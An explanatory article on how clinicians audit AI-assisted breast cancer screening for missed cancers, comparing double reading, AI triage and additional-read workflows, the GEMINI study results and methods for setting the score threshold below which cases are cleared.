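# Human audit of AI-assisted cancer diagnosis: how clinicians check for missed cancers

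## Screening, missed cancers and the human check

Cancer screening means testing people who feel well, so that doctors can find a cancer early, when treatment is more likely to work. A trained clinician, called a reader, examines images or samples from the test, such as a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) or a slide of cells from the cervix, and decides whether the person needs further tests. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now score the same material for how likely it is to show cancer. Some health services use the score to decide how much human attention each case gets, which is called triage. In the most automated designs, nobody looks at the lowest-scoring cases before the result goes out. Human audit of such a system means looking for the cancers it misses.

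Long before AI arrived, breast screening programmes had readers work in pairs and traced the cancers they missed.

### One mammogram through a European programme

England's breast screening programme invites women for a mammogram every three years from age 50 until they turn 71. In 2024/25 it screened 2.15 million women and found 19,291 cancers, about 9 for every 1,000 women, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026).

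One of those women might be 56 and have no symptoms. She has her mammogram at a clinic or a mobile unit and goes home. Two readers then judge the images. The UK government's *Breast screening: guidance for image reading* (2024) makes this double reading mandatory in England. The second reader may know what the first decided, because blind reading is optional in the software. If neither reader sees anything suspicious, she should get a normal result within two weeks, and her next invitation comes three years later.

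If the two readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a small panel decides. Some services also arbitrate cases that both readers flagged, to lower a high recall rate. Recall means calling the woman back for further tests. Under the *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment*, these tests are more imaging (usually mammography and ultrasound), a clinical examination and, if the findings warrant it, a needle biopsy to collect tissue for a pathologist to examine.

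In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026) analysed recall decisions for 401,682 English women screened between 2012 and 2014. Two readers assessed each woman, and neither could see the other's decision. They disagreed about 14,262 women (3.6%). At least one reader wanted to recall 26,929 women, and the centres eventually recalled 15,979.

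Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 mammograms in the southern Netherlands. The first readers' recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses. The second readers recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 did not. The region recalled every woman whom either reader flagged, with no arbitration, so there were probably more false alarms than an English service would see for the same gain. Coolen and colleagues also note, as a limitation, that first readers who know a colleague will look too may not read as they would alone.

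In the United States a single reader is the norm, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. Replacing one reader with AI would therefore leave nobody looking at the images in most American practices, whereas in England one person would still look at every image.

### Why programmes want AI, and where a score can enter

England's 2.15 million screens a year require some 4.3 million readings before any arbitration, nearly all of them of normal images. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) note in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* that more than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer. They also cite a study in which the workload of American academic radiologists grew by 60% between 2008 and 2020, while the number of doctors entering the specialty did not keep pace with the volume of imaging. Cost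 seems to matter less than the supply of readers. Coolen and colleagues put the cost of a Dutch screening examination in 2014 at €66, less than a tenth of which went to the radiologists who read the images.

Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies covering about a million screens and grouped the uses of AI by where its score enters the screening pathway. The software can mark suspicious areas on the image while people still make every decision. It can replace one of the two readers, usually with a human arbitrating when the software and the remaining reader disagree. Or it can triage cases, with the score determining whether two people, one person or, below some threshold, nobody reads each one. A few triage designs also recall the highest-scoring women automatically.

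Official guidelines differ on which of these to use. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, as they stood in July 2026, suggest keeping two readers, with AI support, and suggest against a single reader with AI. Both recommendations are conditional, and the guideline group rated the evidence for them as very low certainty. Italian medical societies' guidelines call for using AI to decide which mammograms get one reader and which get two, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI*.

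### Counting the errors

The table illustrates the vocabulary with 10,000 hypothetical women, 80 of whom have cancer. The AI classifies 7,000 of them as negative. These are the cleared cases, which no human reads before the results go out. Human readers assess the other 3,000 as usual.

| What happens | Have cancer | Do not have cancer | All women |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI clears the case and nobody reads it | 8 | 6,992 | 7,000 |
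| Readers judge the case and do not recall | 12 | 2,688 | 2,700 |
| Readers recall the woman | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with cancer whom a test flags. The AI kept 72 of the 80 cancers for a human to read, so its sensitivity at this threshold is 90%. The whole pathway recalled 60 of the 80, or 75%. *Specificity* is the share of people without cancer whom the test does not flag. It is about 70% for the AI alone (6,992 of 9,920) and 97.6% for the whole pathway. The *recall rate* is 3%. These figures are made up but realistic. In *Screening mammography*, a study of 54,808 women screened in and around Copenhagen in 2012 and 2013, double reading had a sensitivity of 72.0% and a specificity of 97.6%.

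The *negative predictive value* is the share of cases called negative that are free of cancer. Here it is 6,992 of the 7,000 cleared cases, or 99.9%. The *false omission rate* is the share of cases called negative that do contain cancer, which is the remaining 8 of the 7,000, or 0.11%.

The 99.9% negative predictive value is close to useless as a safety claim, because when a disease is this rare the value is high almost whatever the software does. A program that ignored the image and printed "no cancer" for everyone would be right about 9,920 of the 10,000 women, a negative predictive value of 99.2%, and would miss every cancer. The AI in the table scores less than one percentage point higher, and it still cleared a tenth of the women with cancer. The better number to ask for is the sensitivity, or the count of cancers among the cleared women.

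Human readers also miss cancers, and would have missed some of the 8 anyway. Bernstein and colleagues subtract such cases when they estimate how many additional cancers are missed because of clearing. This is fair, but it requires a record of what readers would have decided, which a service no longer has once its readers stop reading those cases.

### Why a missed cancer is the worse error

A false positive occurs when readers recall a woman who doesn't have cancer, and a false negative occurs when a woman who has cancer is told that nothing suspicious was found. Both do harm, but only a false positive leads to follow-up tests that can reveal the error.

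In 2023/24, screening services in England referred 68,664 women for further checks, and 16,677 of them had cancer (NHS England, *Record breast screening level*, 2025). For most of the other 52,000 or so, the recall could be called an error, but it was soon corrected because it led to further tests. A woman with a false negative gets no further tests, because her result closes the episode. She has no appointment until the next round, and a reassuring letter may make her slower to act on a lump. The cancer is found when it causes symptoms or when the next mammogram shows it, months or years later and possibly at a different hospital.

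False positives still matter. In American data reported in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, women screened every year for ten years had a 56% chance of at least one false-positive recall with digital mammography, and about 50% with tomosynthesis, which images the breast in thin slices. With screening every two years, the figures were 38% and 36%. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* estimates that European programmes recall some 3 to 7% of women per round, against 10 to 12% in the United States. Each recall causes some worry and takes a day of tests, and some women have a needle biopsy. A human check that catches more cancers by recalling far more people may not reduce harm overall, because the extra recalls also do harm.

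Screening can also lead to overdiagnosis, which means finding and treating a real cancer that would never have troubled the person. NHS England acknowledges that this happens to some women. Nobody can tell which ones, since the biopsy is positive and the treatment looks like a success. In Coolen and colleagues' study, 59% of the invasive cancers that only the second reader caught were of the lowest grade, the least aggressive kind, against 40% of those the first reader caught. Some of the second reader's additional finds were surely worth having, but others may have been overdiagnosed, and missing such a cancer spares the woman an operation. A screening system, with or without AI, therefore cannot be judged only by how many cancers it finds.

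Counting interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due, avoids much of this problem. Most are found because they cause symptoms, so few are harmless. *False-Negative Review from the Mammography Audit* (Garrett, Brodsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that they can also have more aggressive features and have more often spread to the lymph nodes. For every 1,000 women screened in England, about 9 have a cancer found at the screen and about 3 develop an interval cancer, according to the UK government's guidance, *Breast screening: reporting, classification and monitoring of interval cancers* (2024).

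Not all 3 are mistakes. On review, about 80% of English interval cancers show nothing on the earlier mammogram, and some of them had presumably not begun to grow. Another 13% show changes so subtle that most readers would have passed them as normal. Most readers would have caught the last 7%, and only these count as "false negatives" in the interval-cancer guidance. Research studies usually count every interval cancer as a miss, as do the Danish figures above. Anyone comparing 7% in one document with 28% in another should check which definition each uses.

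Interval cancers have other weaknesses as a measure. The full count for a three-year screening round takes three years, and by then the AI vendor may have replaced the software. The count also depends on the length of the round, so the 1.6 per 1,000 that Coolen and colleagues found over two years in the Netherlands does not show that Dutch readers are better than English ones. If a missed cancer causes no symptoms before the next mammogram finds it, the programme leaves it out of the count and records it as a success of the later screen.

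### The misses that a system's own records leave out

If the service in the table checked its AI's performance using the records of every woman with a confirmed cancer, it would find only 60 cases, because only recalled women had biopsies. All 60 would have AI scores above the threshold, because clinicians read only those cases and recalled women only after reading their cases. The AI would therefore appear to have caught 60 cancers out of 60, when it actually caught 72 out of 80.

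Verification bias arises when only people who have already been flagged get the definitive test, so the cancers in everyone else are missing from the data. It tends to exaggerate the accuracy of whoever decides who gets tested. In most research so far that has been the human readers, but when the AI clears patients, the bias favours the AI. In the Danish data behind *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, women whom the AI flagged but the radiologists had cleared got no further tests, so a cancer that only the AI had spotted could look like a false alarm unless it surfaced later.

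To find missed cancers, researchers need to learn what happened to the people with negative results, most simply by linking the screening records to a cancer registry. Many studies don't do this. Sossavi and colleagues found that only 7 of the 13 studies they examined had linked negative screens to a regional or national registry.

Routine quality control can have the same gap. American mammography clinics must run a yearly audit, and the federal rule, as printed in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires them to compute three figures: the share of positive mammograms that lead to a cancer diagnosis, the number of cancers detected per 1,000 women, and the recall rate. All three come from women whom somebody flagged. A clinic must also review the earlier images when it learns that a past patient has breast cancer, but it may never learn of a cancer in a patient who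 has moved to another state.

The detection rate gives some indication of missed cancers, because a system that misses more will find fewer, but it also varies by chance. Suppose a software update doubled the cancers among the cleared cases in the table, from 8 to 16. The readers would then find about 53 cancers instead of 60. Chance alone moves a count of 60 up or down by about 8 from one year to the next, so a service of this size would most likely not notice the change.

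### What the human in the loop is doing

Vendors and health services often promise that a human stays "in the loop". The phrase can refer to at least three jobs, some of which protect patients much more than others.

One check is to have a person read every case. The reader looks at each woman's images before her result goes out, and so may find a cancer the software missed while there is still time to help her. The chance of finding it depends on whether the reader judges the images independently or relies on the software's score. The large trials of AI in breast screening have mostly kept human readers in this role.

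Arbitrators decide disputed cases, so they see a case only after a reader, human or software, has flagged it. According to the English image-reading guidance, arbitration can therefore raise specificity and spare women needless recalls, but it cannot raise sensitivity. In Quinn and colleagues' study, both readers had passed 2,925 of the women who had a cancer diagnosis by the end of the next screening round. Many of those cancers would have been invisible or absent at the time, but an arbitrator had no chance to catch any that were visible, because the readers had not disagreed. The same holds if one of the two readers is an AI. If a service clears low-scoring cases automatically and has a consultant settle disputes, it has a human in the loop, but the consultant never sees the cleared cases.

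In the last of the three checks, the retrospective audit, readers review a sample of the cases that the AI called negative to estimate how many cancers it missed. This is the only check designed for cases that nobody read, and it provides an estimate years before the interval cancer data are available. It protects the population more than any one patient. If the audit reader spots a cancer, the service can still recall that woman, but for women outside the sample, the audit only estimates how many cancers were missed.

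## Choosing which cases a person reads

A retrospective audit checks results that have already gone out. Whether anyone can catch a missed cancer before the result goes out depends on the workflow, which sets the order in which people and software judge a case and what happens when they disagree. Programmes have tried five main workflows. If a woman's mammogram shows a small cancer but the AI gives the scan a low score, the number of people who might still spot the cancer ranges from two to none, depending on the workflow.

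### Who can catch a cancer the AI misses

In the oldest workflow, the AI only marks suspicious areas, and both readers can still notice a cancer it did not mark. Germany's PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, kept two radiologists on every examination. Marking does not reduce the number of readings. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, note that an earlier generation of this software, computer-aided detection, led to more recalls, more biopsies and longer reading times without finding more cancers. They argue that modern AI is a different technology with more potential, depending on where it enters the workflow.

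If the AI instead replaces one reader, only the remaining reader can catch a cancer that the AI scored low. That reader also has to persuade the arbitrator, because the AI's reading was negative.

Replacing one of two radiologists with AI can find more cancers overall but miss some that the two radiologists would have caught. In a German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists and an AI system independently judged the mammograms of 15,356 women, and a consensus conference reviewed every case that any of the three had flagged. This turned up 115 cancers, of which the AI had missed 13 and the two radiologists had missed 10. If the AI had replaced one radiologist, the programme would have found 110 or 111 cancers instead of 105. It would have gained the 10 that only the AI flagged and lost four or five others.

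The cancers that only the AI found also differed in type from those it missed. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found had the profile of a slow-growing type, and Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge that this may raise concerns about overdiagnosis. Four of the 13 that the AI missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type. These numbers are small, but they are a reason to look at which cancers a workflow misses as well as how many.

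In a third workflow, high-scoring cases get two readers and low-scoring ones get one, so only one person can catch a cancer in a low-scoring case. The Swedish MASAI trial sent about 90% of examinations to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Radiology Business' *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%* reports that researchers in France applied an AI retrospectively to 55,589 mammograms. The AI rated 77% of them low-risk, so the programme could have dropped about that share of its second readings, or somewhat under 40% of all readings. One of the 12 additional cancers in the study was in the low-risk group.

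In the additional-read workflow, two people read every case as usual, without seeing the AI's opinion. If they decide not to recall a woman but the software has flagged her images, a senior reader or a panel reviews her case. This extra review may catch cancers that both readers missed, and the readers still have their usual chance of finding any cancer the AI misses. It also leads to more work and more recalls.

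The AI can clear low-scoring cases alone, so no person checks them for missed cancers before the result goes out. A Spanish trial called AITIC tested a version of this on 31,301 women, according to cancer.fr. Clearing cases this way can save more than half the work of double reading, which is the most a workflow can save if one person still reads every case. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian proposal to send only high-scoring examinations to a radiologist. In retrospective data, it cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

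| Workflow | Human readings before the result | Who can catch a cancer that the AI scores low | Effect on the number of readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI marks suspicious areas | Two | Both readers | None |
| AI as second reader | One, plus arbitration of disagreements | One reader, if the arbitrator agrees | Saves up to half |
| AI sends cases to one reader or two | One for low scores, two for high | One reader | Saves up to half |
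| AI as an additional read | Two, plus a review of cases that only the AI flagged | Both readers | Adds a few per cent |
| AI clears low-scoring cases | None for low scores | Nobody | Can save more than half |

The table assumes a programme that starts from double reading. The workflows appear to find similar total numbers of cancers. Sossavi and colleagues pooled their 13 studies and found that programmes using AI detected 1.01 times as many cancers as double reading (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.07). Recalls did not differ either. But the pooled studies used different software in different countries, so it is hard to tell how much of any difference comes from the workflow. A better comparison would run one AI system on one group of women and vary only the workflow.

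### GEMINI: one group of women, 17 workflows

The GEMINI study, reported by De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, followed 10,889 women whom NHS Grampian screened in north-east Scotland between February and October 2023. The AI software was Mia, from Kheiron Medical Technologies. Before collecting data, the team specified 17 workflows to compare and named one as primary. They ran one workflow live, as an additional read, and simulated the other 16 from the recorded opinions of the readers and the AI.

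Every woman had ordinary double reading, with arbitration where needed, and the readers did not see the AI's results. This routine reading found 106 cancers, or 9.7 per 1,000 women. The service then reopened 1,345 cases, about one in eight, that the AI had flagged for recall but the readers had decided not to recall. Two or three senior readers reviewed each one, with the suspicious areas outlined in yellow. They recalled 55 women, of whom 11 (20%) had cancer, close to the centre's usual rate of about 22% for routine recalls. The service therefore reopened about 122 cases for each extra cancer found.

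Seven of the 11 cancers were invasive, all of intermediate or high grade. The other four were ductal carcinoma in situ, which has not yet spread beyond the milk ducts, and three of those were high-grade. These cancers therefore look less like overdiagnosis than the slow-growing ones in the German study, though 11 cases are too few to be sure. *The future of AI in breast screening* (Caffrey, 2026) reports that Gerald Lip, the project's clinical lead, said none of them was obvious on first reading. However, four had already been through arbitration, where one of the first two readers had wanted to recall the woman and the arbitrator had decided against it, so the additional read also caught cancers that human arbitration had wrongly dismissed.

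Of the 1,345 reviews, which a member of the team timed with a stopwatch, 848 (63%) took 30 seconds or less and another 357 took up to a minute. Longer reviews were more likely to end in recall. Fewer than 1% of those that took 30 seconds or less did, compared with 5 of the 16 that took more than two minutes. The recorded reasons suggest that the panel was efficient rather than careless, since in over half the dismissed cases it had compared the image with the woman's earlier mammograms and found no notable change. The AI could not make that comparison because it analyses only the current images. The panel also caught three of the 11 cancers in reviews of 30 seconds or less.

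If each review took the middle of its time band, the reviews took about 12 hours in total, or 24 to 35 hours of readers' time if the whole panel sat through each one. Double reading for the same women would take about 360 hours, based on the average of 59 seconds per reading that de Vries and colleagues give. The recalls were probably a larger burden than the reviews. In NHS Grampian's account of the project, staff describe planning extra clinic capacity for them and writing new procedures.

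De Vries and colleagues suggest that giving the software access to earlier mammograms might reduce needless reviews. This seems plausible given the panel's reasons for dismissing so many cases. But the Norwegian study that Yao and Chae discuss found no significant change in accuracy when its AI took earlier scans into account, though that study used a different product, which read tomosynthesis.

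### What the additional read cost elsewhere

Hungary had used the same product in the same way two years earlier. Ng and colleagues report 24 extra cancers from 70 extra recalls across pilots and live use at four sites. In the pilots, the AI reopened about 11% of cases, more than the sites could handle, so they set a stricter threshold before going live. In live use, it reopened 1,186 of 15,953 cases (7.4%), and the reviewers recalled 48 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Ng worked for Kheiron and also co-wrote the GEMINI paper.

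In the German study, the usual consensus conference reviewed the cases the AI flagged, and its caseload rose from 1,403 to 2,264. It recalled 149 more women and found 10 more cancers. It therefore recalled about 17% of the cases that only the AI had flagged, while the Scottish and Hungarian reviewers recalled about 4% and found a similar number of cancers. The software and populations differed, but the comparison suggests that the number of needless recalls from an additional read depends heavily on who reviews the flags. An experienced panel willing to dismiss most flags can prevent many of these recalls.

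### "Triage" and "triage negatives"

The additional read finds cancers but doesn't save work. GEMINI simulated two ways to save work by dropping the second human reader, and their names are easy to confuse.

Under *triage*, the AI replaces the second reader whenever its output matches the first reader's decision, and the service recalls the woman or gives her a normal result accordingly. If they differ, the service ignores the AI's output and a second person reads the case, as in ordinary double reading.

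In *Triage negatives*, a second person reads each case unless the AI and the first reader both classify it as "no recall". In both workflows a human reads every mammogram, so neither produces cleared cases.

Each workflow also needs a threshold. Kheiron supplies preset ones, and GEMINI used four, numbered from 1 (flags the fewest women) to 4 (flags the most). The table shows results for six of the 17 workflows, with changes relative to routine double reading. The cancer counts were calculated from percentages in the supplement to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026).

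| Workflow | Threshold | Cancers found | Change in recall rate | Change in readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine double reading | None | 106 | None | None |
| Additional read (live) | 2 | 117 | +11.3% | +6% |
| Additional read | 1 | 116 | +9.3% | +4% |
| Triage | 1 | 105 | −5.8% | −44% |
| Triage negatives | 3 | 106 | −12.2% | −37% |
| Triage negatives with additional read (primary) | 3 and 2 | 117 | −0.8% | −31% |
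| Triage negatives with additional read | 2 and 1 | 115 | −5.6% | −36% |

Triage at threshold 1 saved 44% of readings but found one cancer fewer than double reading, while triage negatives at threshold 3 saved 37% and lost none. The threshold explains this difference better than the more cautious design of triage negatives does. In either workflow, a cancer that double reading would have found can be missed only if the first reader and the AI both clear it, because the case then gets no second reader. Threshold 1 flags the fewest women, so more cases go without a second reader. At threshold 3, the AI flagged every cancer that the first reader had cleared and the second had caught. Triage negatives also lost a cancer at threshold 2, which flags fewer women than threshold 3.

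As in the German study, the single cancer lost by triage is a net figure. Adding the live additional read to ordinary double reading found 11 more cancers than double reading alone, while adding it to triage at threshold 1 found only eight more than double reading alone. Triage must therefore have missed three cancers that double reading had found, and offset two of those losses by recalling women whom the arbitrator had sent home.

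The two designs differ most in recalls. At threshold 2, triage raised the recall rate by 1.4%, while triage negatives cut it by 14.8%. Under triage, a woman is recalled if the first reader and the AI agree to it, without a second reader who could object. Triage negatives keeps the second reader for these cases, and it also avoids recalls that only the second reader would have prompted. At threshold 3, this spared about 60 women a recall, and none of their original recalls had found a cancer.

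The primary workflow, which combines triage negatives with the additional read, would have found 117 cancers, 10.4% more than double reading (90% confidence interval 5.5 to 16.3%). The recall rate would barely change, because the additional read would recall 55 more women and triage negatives would recall 60 fewer. The widely quoted saving of 31% assumes that one person reviews each reopened case. The saving falls to 25% with two reviewers and 19% with three, and the live study used two or three.

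Three other combinations met the test for superiority over double reading on every measure: cancers found, recall rate, sensitivity, specificity, and the share of recalls that led to a cancer diagnosis. The test was lenient, with a one-sided 10% error rate and no correction for the number of tests. For two of the three, the 90% confidence interval for the recall rate includes a slight increase. The evidence for the gain in cancers found is stronger, because the additional read detected all 11 in real women.

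### How far to trust the simulations

The simulated workflows used first readers' decisions from a service in which a colleague would also read every case. A reader who knows that only software will check a "no recall" decision might recall more women, or might rely on the software and look less carefully. Second readers' work would also change, because they would see few plainly normal cases. De Vries and colleagues say the simulations could not capture such changes. They also suspect that taking part in the study made the routine readers perform better than usual, which would make the AI's contribution look smaller than it would be in an ordinary year.

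"No cancers lost" means that the workflow missed none of the 106 cancers that double reading found. Cancers that both readers and the AI missed are not in the figures. They would surface as interval cancers over the following three years, and de Vries and colleagues did not have that follow-up when they published in March 2026. Without it, they could not measure the true sensitivity of the readers or the AI, or tell whether the 11 extra finds reduced the number of interval cancers. Also, a workflow that misses nearly 3% of the cancers found by double reading could still miss none in a sample of only 106.

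The team sent the AI only examinations with exactly one of each of the four standard views. The AI rejected 1,260 of these, about a tenth, because they fell outside its intended use. In practice, examinations the AI can't read would go to ordinary double reading, which is safe but saves nothing. Across all the women whose images the AI received, the 31% saving falls to about 28%.

A software fault did more damage. Computers timed out after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the images of 4,992 women, 29% of those eligible, never reached the AI. This probably did not bias the results, because readers found cancer at almost the same rate in the women affected (10.2 per 1,000) as in the others (10.3). But the fault and the rejected examinations together would have cut the 31% saving to about 20%, and a service that had already reduced its staff would have needed readers at short notice for thousands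 of extra second readings. A workflow that drops the second reader must therefore call one in when the AI result is missing. In a workflow that adds a read instead, the same fault is less dangerous because the women still have two readers, but it is easier to overlook that the extra check did not happen.

GEMINI also tested only one product in one region, and the team paused changes to the mammography machines during the study. The centre does not routinely record ethnicity, as de Vries notes in *Reporting Summary*, so the study could not check whether the AI worked equally well across ethnic groups.

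### Short of readers, or worried about misses

A service that cannot fill its reading rota has most to gain from triage negatives. Lip told Caffrey that recruitment problems were behind Denmark's decision to have AI replace one reader. On GEMINI's figures, triage negatives at threshold 3 would save over a third of readings while one person still looked at every image, and fewer women would be recalled needlessly. Triage at threshold 1 saves seven percentage points more, but it finds fewer cancers and recalls some women on one person's opinion. Adding an additional read to triage negatives is a better choice. This lowers the saving from 37% to 31% and finds 11 more cancers, provided that one senior reader can handle the reopened cases. If the service requires a panel of three, much of the benefit to the rota disappears, and senior readers may be the staff it is shortest of.

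A service that has enough readers and worries mainly about missed cancers should keep double reading and do the additional read as well. This would increase readings by about 6% and recalls by about 11%. Keeping the second reader looks worthwhile because double reading found all the triple-negative cancers that the AI missed in Germany. If the service can't keep up with the reviews or the extra clinics, it could use the stricter threshold, which in GEMINI would have reopened 896 cases instead of 1,345 but missed one of the 11 cancers.

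Triage negatives would not help an American practice where one person reads each case, because there is no second reading to save. The practice could still run the AI after the reader's decision and have a colleague review the cases that only the AI flagged. The yield may differ from GEMINI's, because a double-reading service had missed those 11 cancers.

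## Setting the score below which a case is cleared

In the GEMINI study, de Vries and colleagues used the vendor's preset thresholds. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) argue in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* that setting the threshold is a separate decision, not part of the product, and that the right threshold depends on the clinical setting.

The choice of threshold matters most when the AI clears cases on its own. If a service raises the threshold, the AI clears more cases, which saves readers time and means fewer healthy women are recalled needlessly. But more women with cancer get a normal result that nobody has checked. Every threshold involves this trade-off as long as some cancers score lower than some healthy breasts.

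### The trade in 114,229 American mammograms

Bernstein and colleagues measured the trade-off between clearing more cases and missing more cancers, using 114,229 mammograms taken at one American centre between 2006 and 2023. Of the women screened, 864 were diagnosed with cancer within a year of the mammogram. Radiologists had caught 716 of these cancers at screening and missed 148. The team then scored every mammogram with Mirai, an open-source model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next year. Because radiologists had read every case, the records show which of the cancers they caught would have been missed if Mirai had cleared the low-scoring cases.

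The scores can't be read directly as probabilities of cancer. Of the 1,430 women who scored between 0.19 and 0.20, only 8 (about 0.6%) had cancer.

If the service sets the threshold at 0.20, Mirai clears 85,220 of the 114,229 cases. The *caseload reduction rate*, the share of cases that no longer need a radiologist, is then 75%.

The 85,220 cleared cases include 223 cancers, which gives a *gross false omission rate* of 0.26%. The negative predictive value is therefore 99.7%, although the 223 cancers are a quarter of all those in the sample.

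Radiologists had themselves missed 82 of the 223 cancers. They had caught the other 141, which the new workflow would miss. The *net false omission rate* counts only these 141, so it is 141 out of 85,220, or 0.17%. These 141 are also a fifth of all the cancers the radiologists had found.

The last measure, the *adjusted net false omission rate*, includes an adjustment for cancers that radiologists may now find because they have fewer cases to read and a higher proportion of those cases have cancer. At this threshold, 66 of the cancers they had missed are among the 29,009 cases that still go to a reader. If they now found 30% of the 66, or about 20, the loss would fall from 141 to 121. Dividing 121 by the number of cleared cases gives a rate of 0.14%.

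At a threshold of 0.05, Mirai clears only 36% of cases. These include 49 cancers, 30 of which radiologists had caught. The radiologists still read the cases containing 129 of the cancers they had missed. If they caught 30% of those, they would gain 39 cancers and lose 30, so there would be no net loss. The table gives the same calculation for five thresholds, with the last two columns calculated from Bernstein and colleagues' counts.

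| Threshold | Cases cleared | Cancers among them | Cancers among them that radiologists had caught | Net change in missed cancers if readers find 30% of those they had missed | Share they would have to find to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 3 | 2 | 42 fewer | 1% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 49 | 30 | 9 fewer | 23% |
| 0.10 | 56% | 123 | 75 | 45 more | 75% |
| 0.20 | 75% | 223 | 141 | 121 more | Impossible |
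| 0.30 | 84% | 315 | 205 | 194 more | Impossible |

### Nobody has measured the 30%

Bernstein and colleagues tried assuming that readers would find 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the cancers they had missed, and they say the true figure is unknown. The break-even column doesn't depend on this assumption. It shows the share readers would have to find to make up for the cancers lost by clearing cases. At a threshold of 0.05, that share is 23%. At thresholds of 0.12 and above, which clear at least 61% of cases, readers could not make up the loss even if they found every cancer they had missed.

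A fixed 30% can't be right at every threshold, and Bernstein and colleagues expect the figure to vary. At 0.02, Mirai removes only a tenth of the cases, and readers seem unlikely to find 44 more cancers because they have a tenth fewer cases to read. At 0.05, the share of cancers among the remaining cases rises from about 1 in 130 to 1 in 90, which a reader would probably not notice.

Readers are also limited in what they could find, since most English interval cancers are not visible on the earlier mammogram, even on review. The visible share may well be higher among cancers that the AI scored high, and among those that surface within one year instead of three, so 23% is possible. It still seems a lot to expect from a shorter worklist. Bernstein and colleagues propose measuring the effect in a study where radiologists read the same images without AI and then with it, at several thresholds.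 Until a service has such a result, it would be safer to assume that readers will find no extra cancers and to count the loss at a threshold of 0.05 as 30 cancers.

"No net loss" would also hide the fact that some women would be worse off and others better off. With the threshold at 0.05, 30 women whose cancers a radiologist had caught would get a normal result, and 39 other women would get an earlier diagnosis. A service might accept this trade-off, but it should do so knowingly.

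The losses probably look larger than they need be, because the radiologists also had tomosynthesis images for some of the women, while Mirai can only process ordinary two-dimensional ones. A few of the cancers it cleared may have been hard to see in two dimensions.

### Youden's J and the price of a miss

Mirai's threshold of 0.20 comes from maximizing *Youden's J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Researchers often choose thresholds this way. At 0.20, Mirai has a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 75%.

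J gives equal weight to the two error rates, which have very different denominators. In this sample, one percentage point of sensitivity represents about 9 women with cancer, and one point of specificity represents 1,134 women without it. J therefore counts one missed cancer as no worse than 131 needless readings.

Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that the weight J gives a missed cancer depends only on how common the disease is, not on anyone's choice. In a high-risk clinic where 3% of women had cancer, J would count a missed cancer as equal to 32 readings, although the miss would do just as much harm as in a lower-risk population. Smits objects to using J by default but does not reject it altogether, since it does favour avoiding misses in a population with little disease.

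For clearing mammograms, it gives far too little weight to missed cancers. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) report in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* that a reading in Norway's screening programme took 41 seconds on average. At that rate, 131 readings take about an hour and a half, and few services would knowingly miss a cancer to save a radiologist that much time. Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.20 would save another 44,093 readings but miss another 111 cancers that radiologists had caught, which works out to 397 readings, or four and a half hours, saved for each cancer missed.

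Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, call the search for the highest J inconsistent with decision theory. They want the threshold to come from medical arguments about what each error costs. Wynants and colleagues give the formula for doing this when the score is a well-calibrated risk, meaning that 1% of people with a score of 1% really have the disease:

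threshold = harm of acting needlessly ÷ (harm of acting needlessly + benefit of acting when needed)

Here, "acting" means having a person read the case. If a service thinks that catching one cancer is worth 1,000 readings, the threshold is 1 in 1,001, and a person should read every case with at least that risk.

To choose a threshold, a service first needs to convert Mirai's scores into the number of cases read per cancer caught, which it can do with the counts in Bernstein and colleagues' data. Radiologists read 1,360 cases for each cancer they caught between scores of 0.03 and 0.04, and 630 between 0.04 and 0.05. A service willing to read 1,000 cases to catch one cancer should therefore clear cases scoring below about 0.04, which removes 29% of the caseload. This threshold is approximate because the two score ranges contain only 7 and 12 caught cancers.

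The hard part is deciding how many readings a cancer is worth. In *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*, Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023) tried to infer the value of finding a cancer from what radiologists already do. Most of the team work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates such software. They point out that in a retrospective simulation of clearing, sensitivity can only fall and specificity can only rise, so neither figure can show whether the change is an improvement. Judging that requires weighing cancers lost against false recalls avoided. If experienced radiologists already strike the right balance when they decide whom to recall, American practice values finding one cancer as much as avoiding 162 false recalls. For European double reading, Fan and colleagues estimate the equivalent number at 111.

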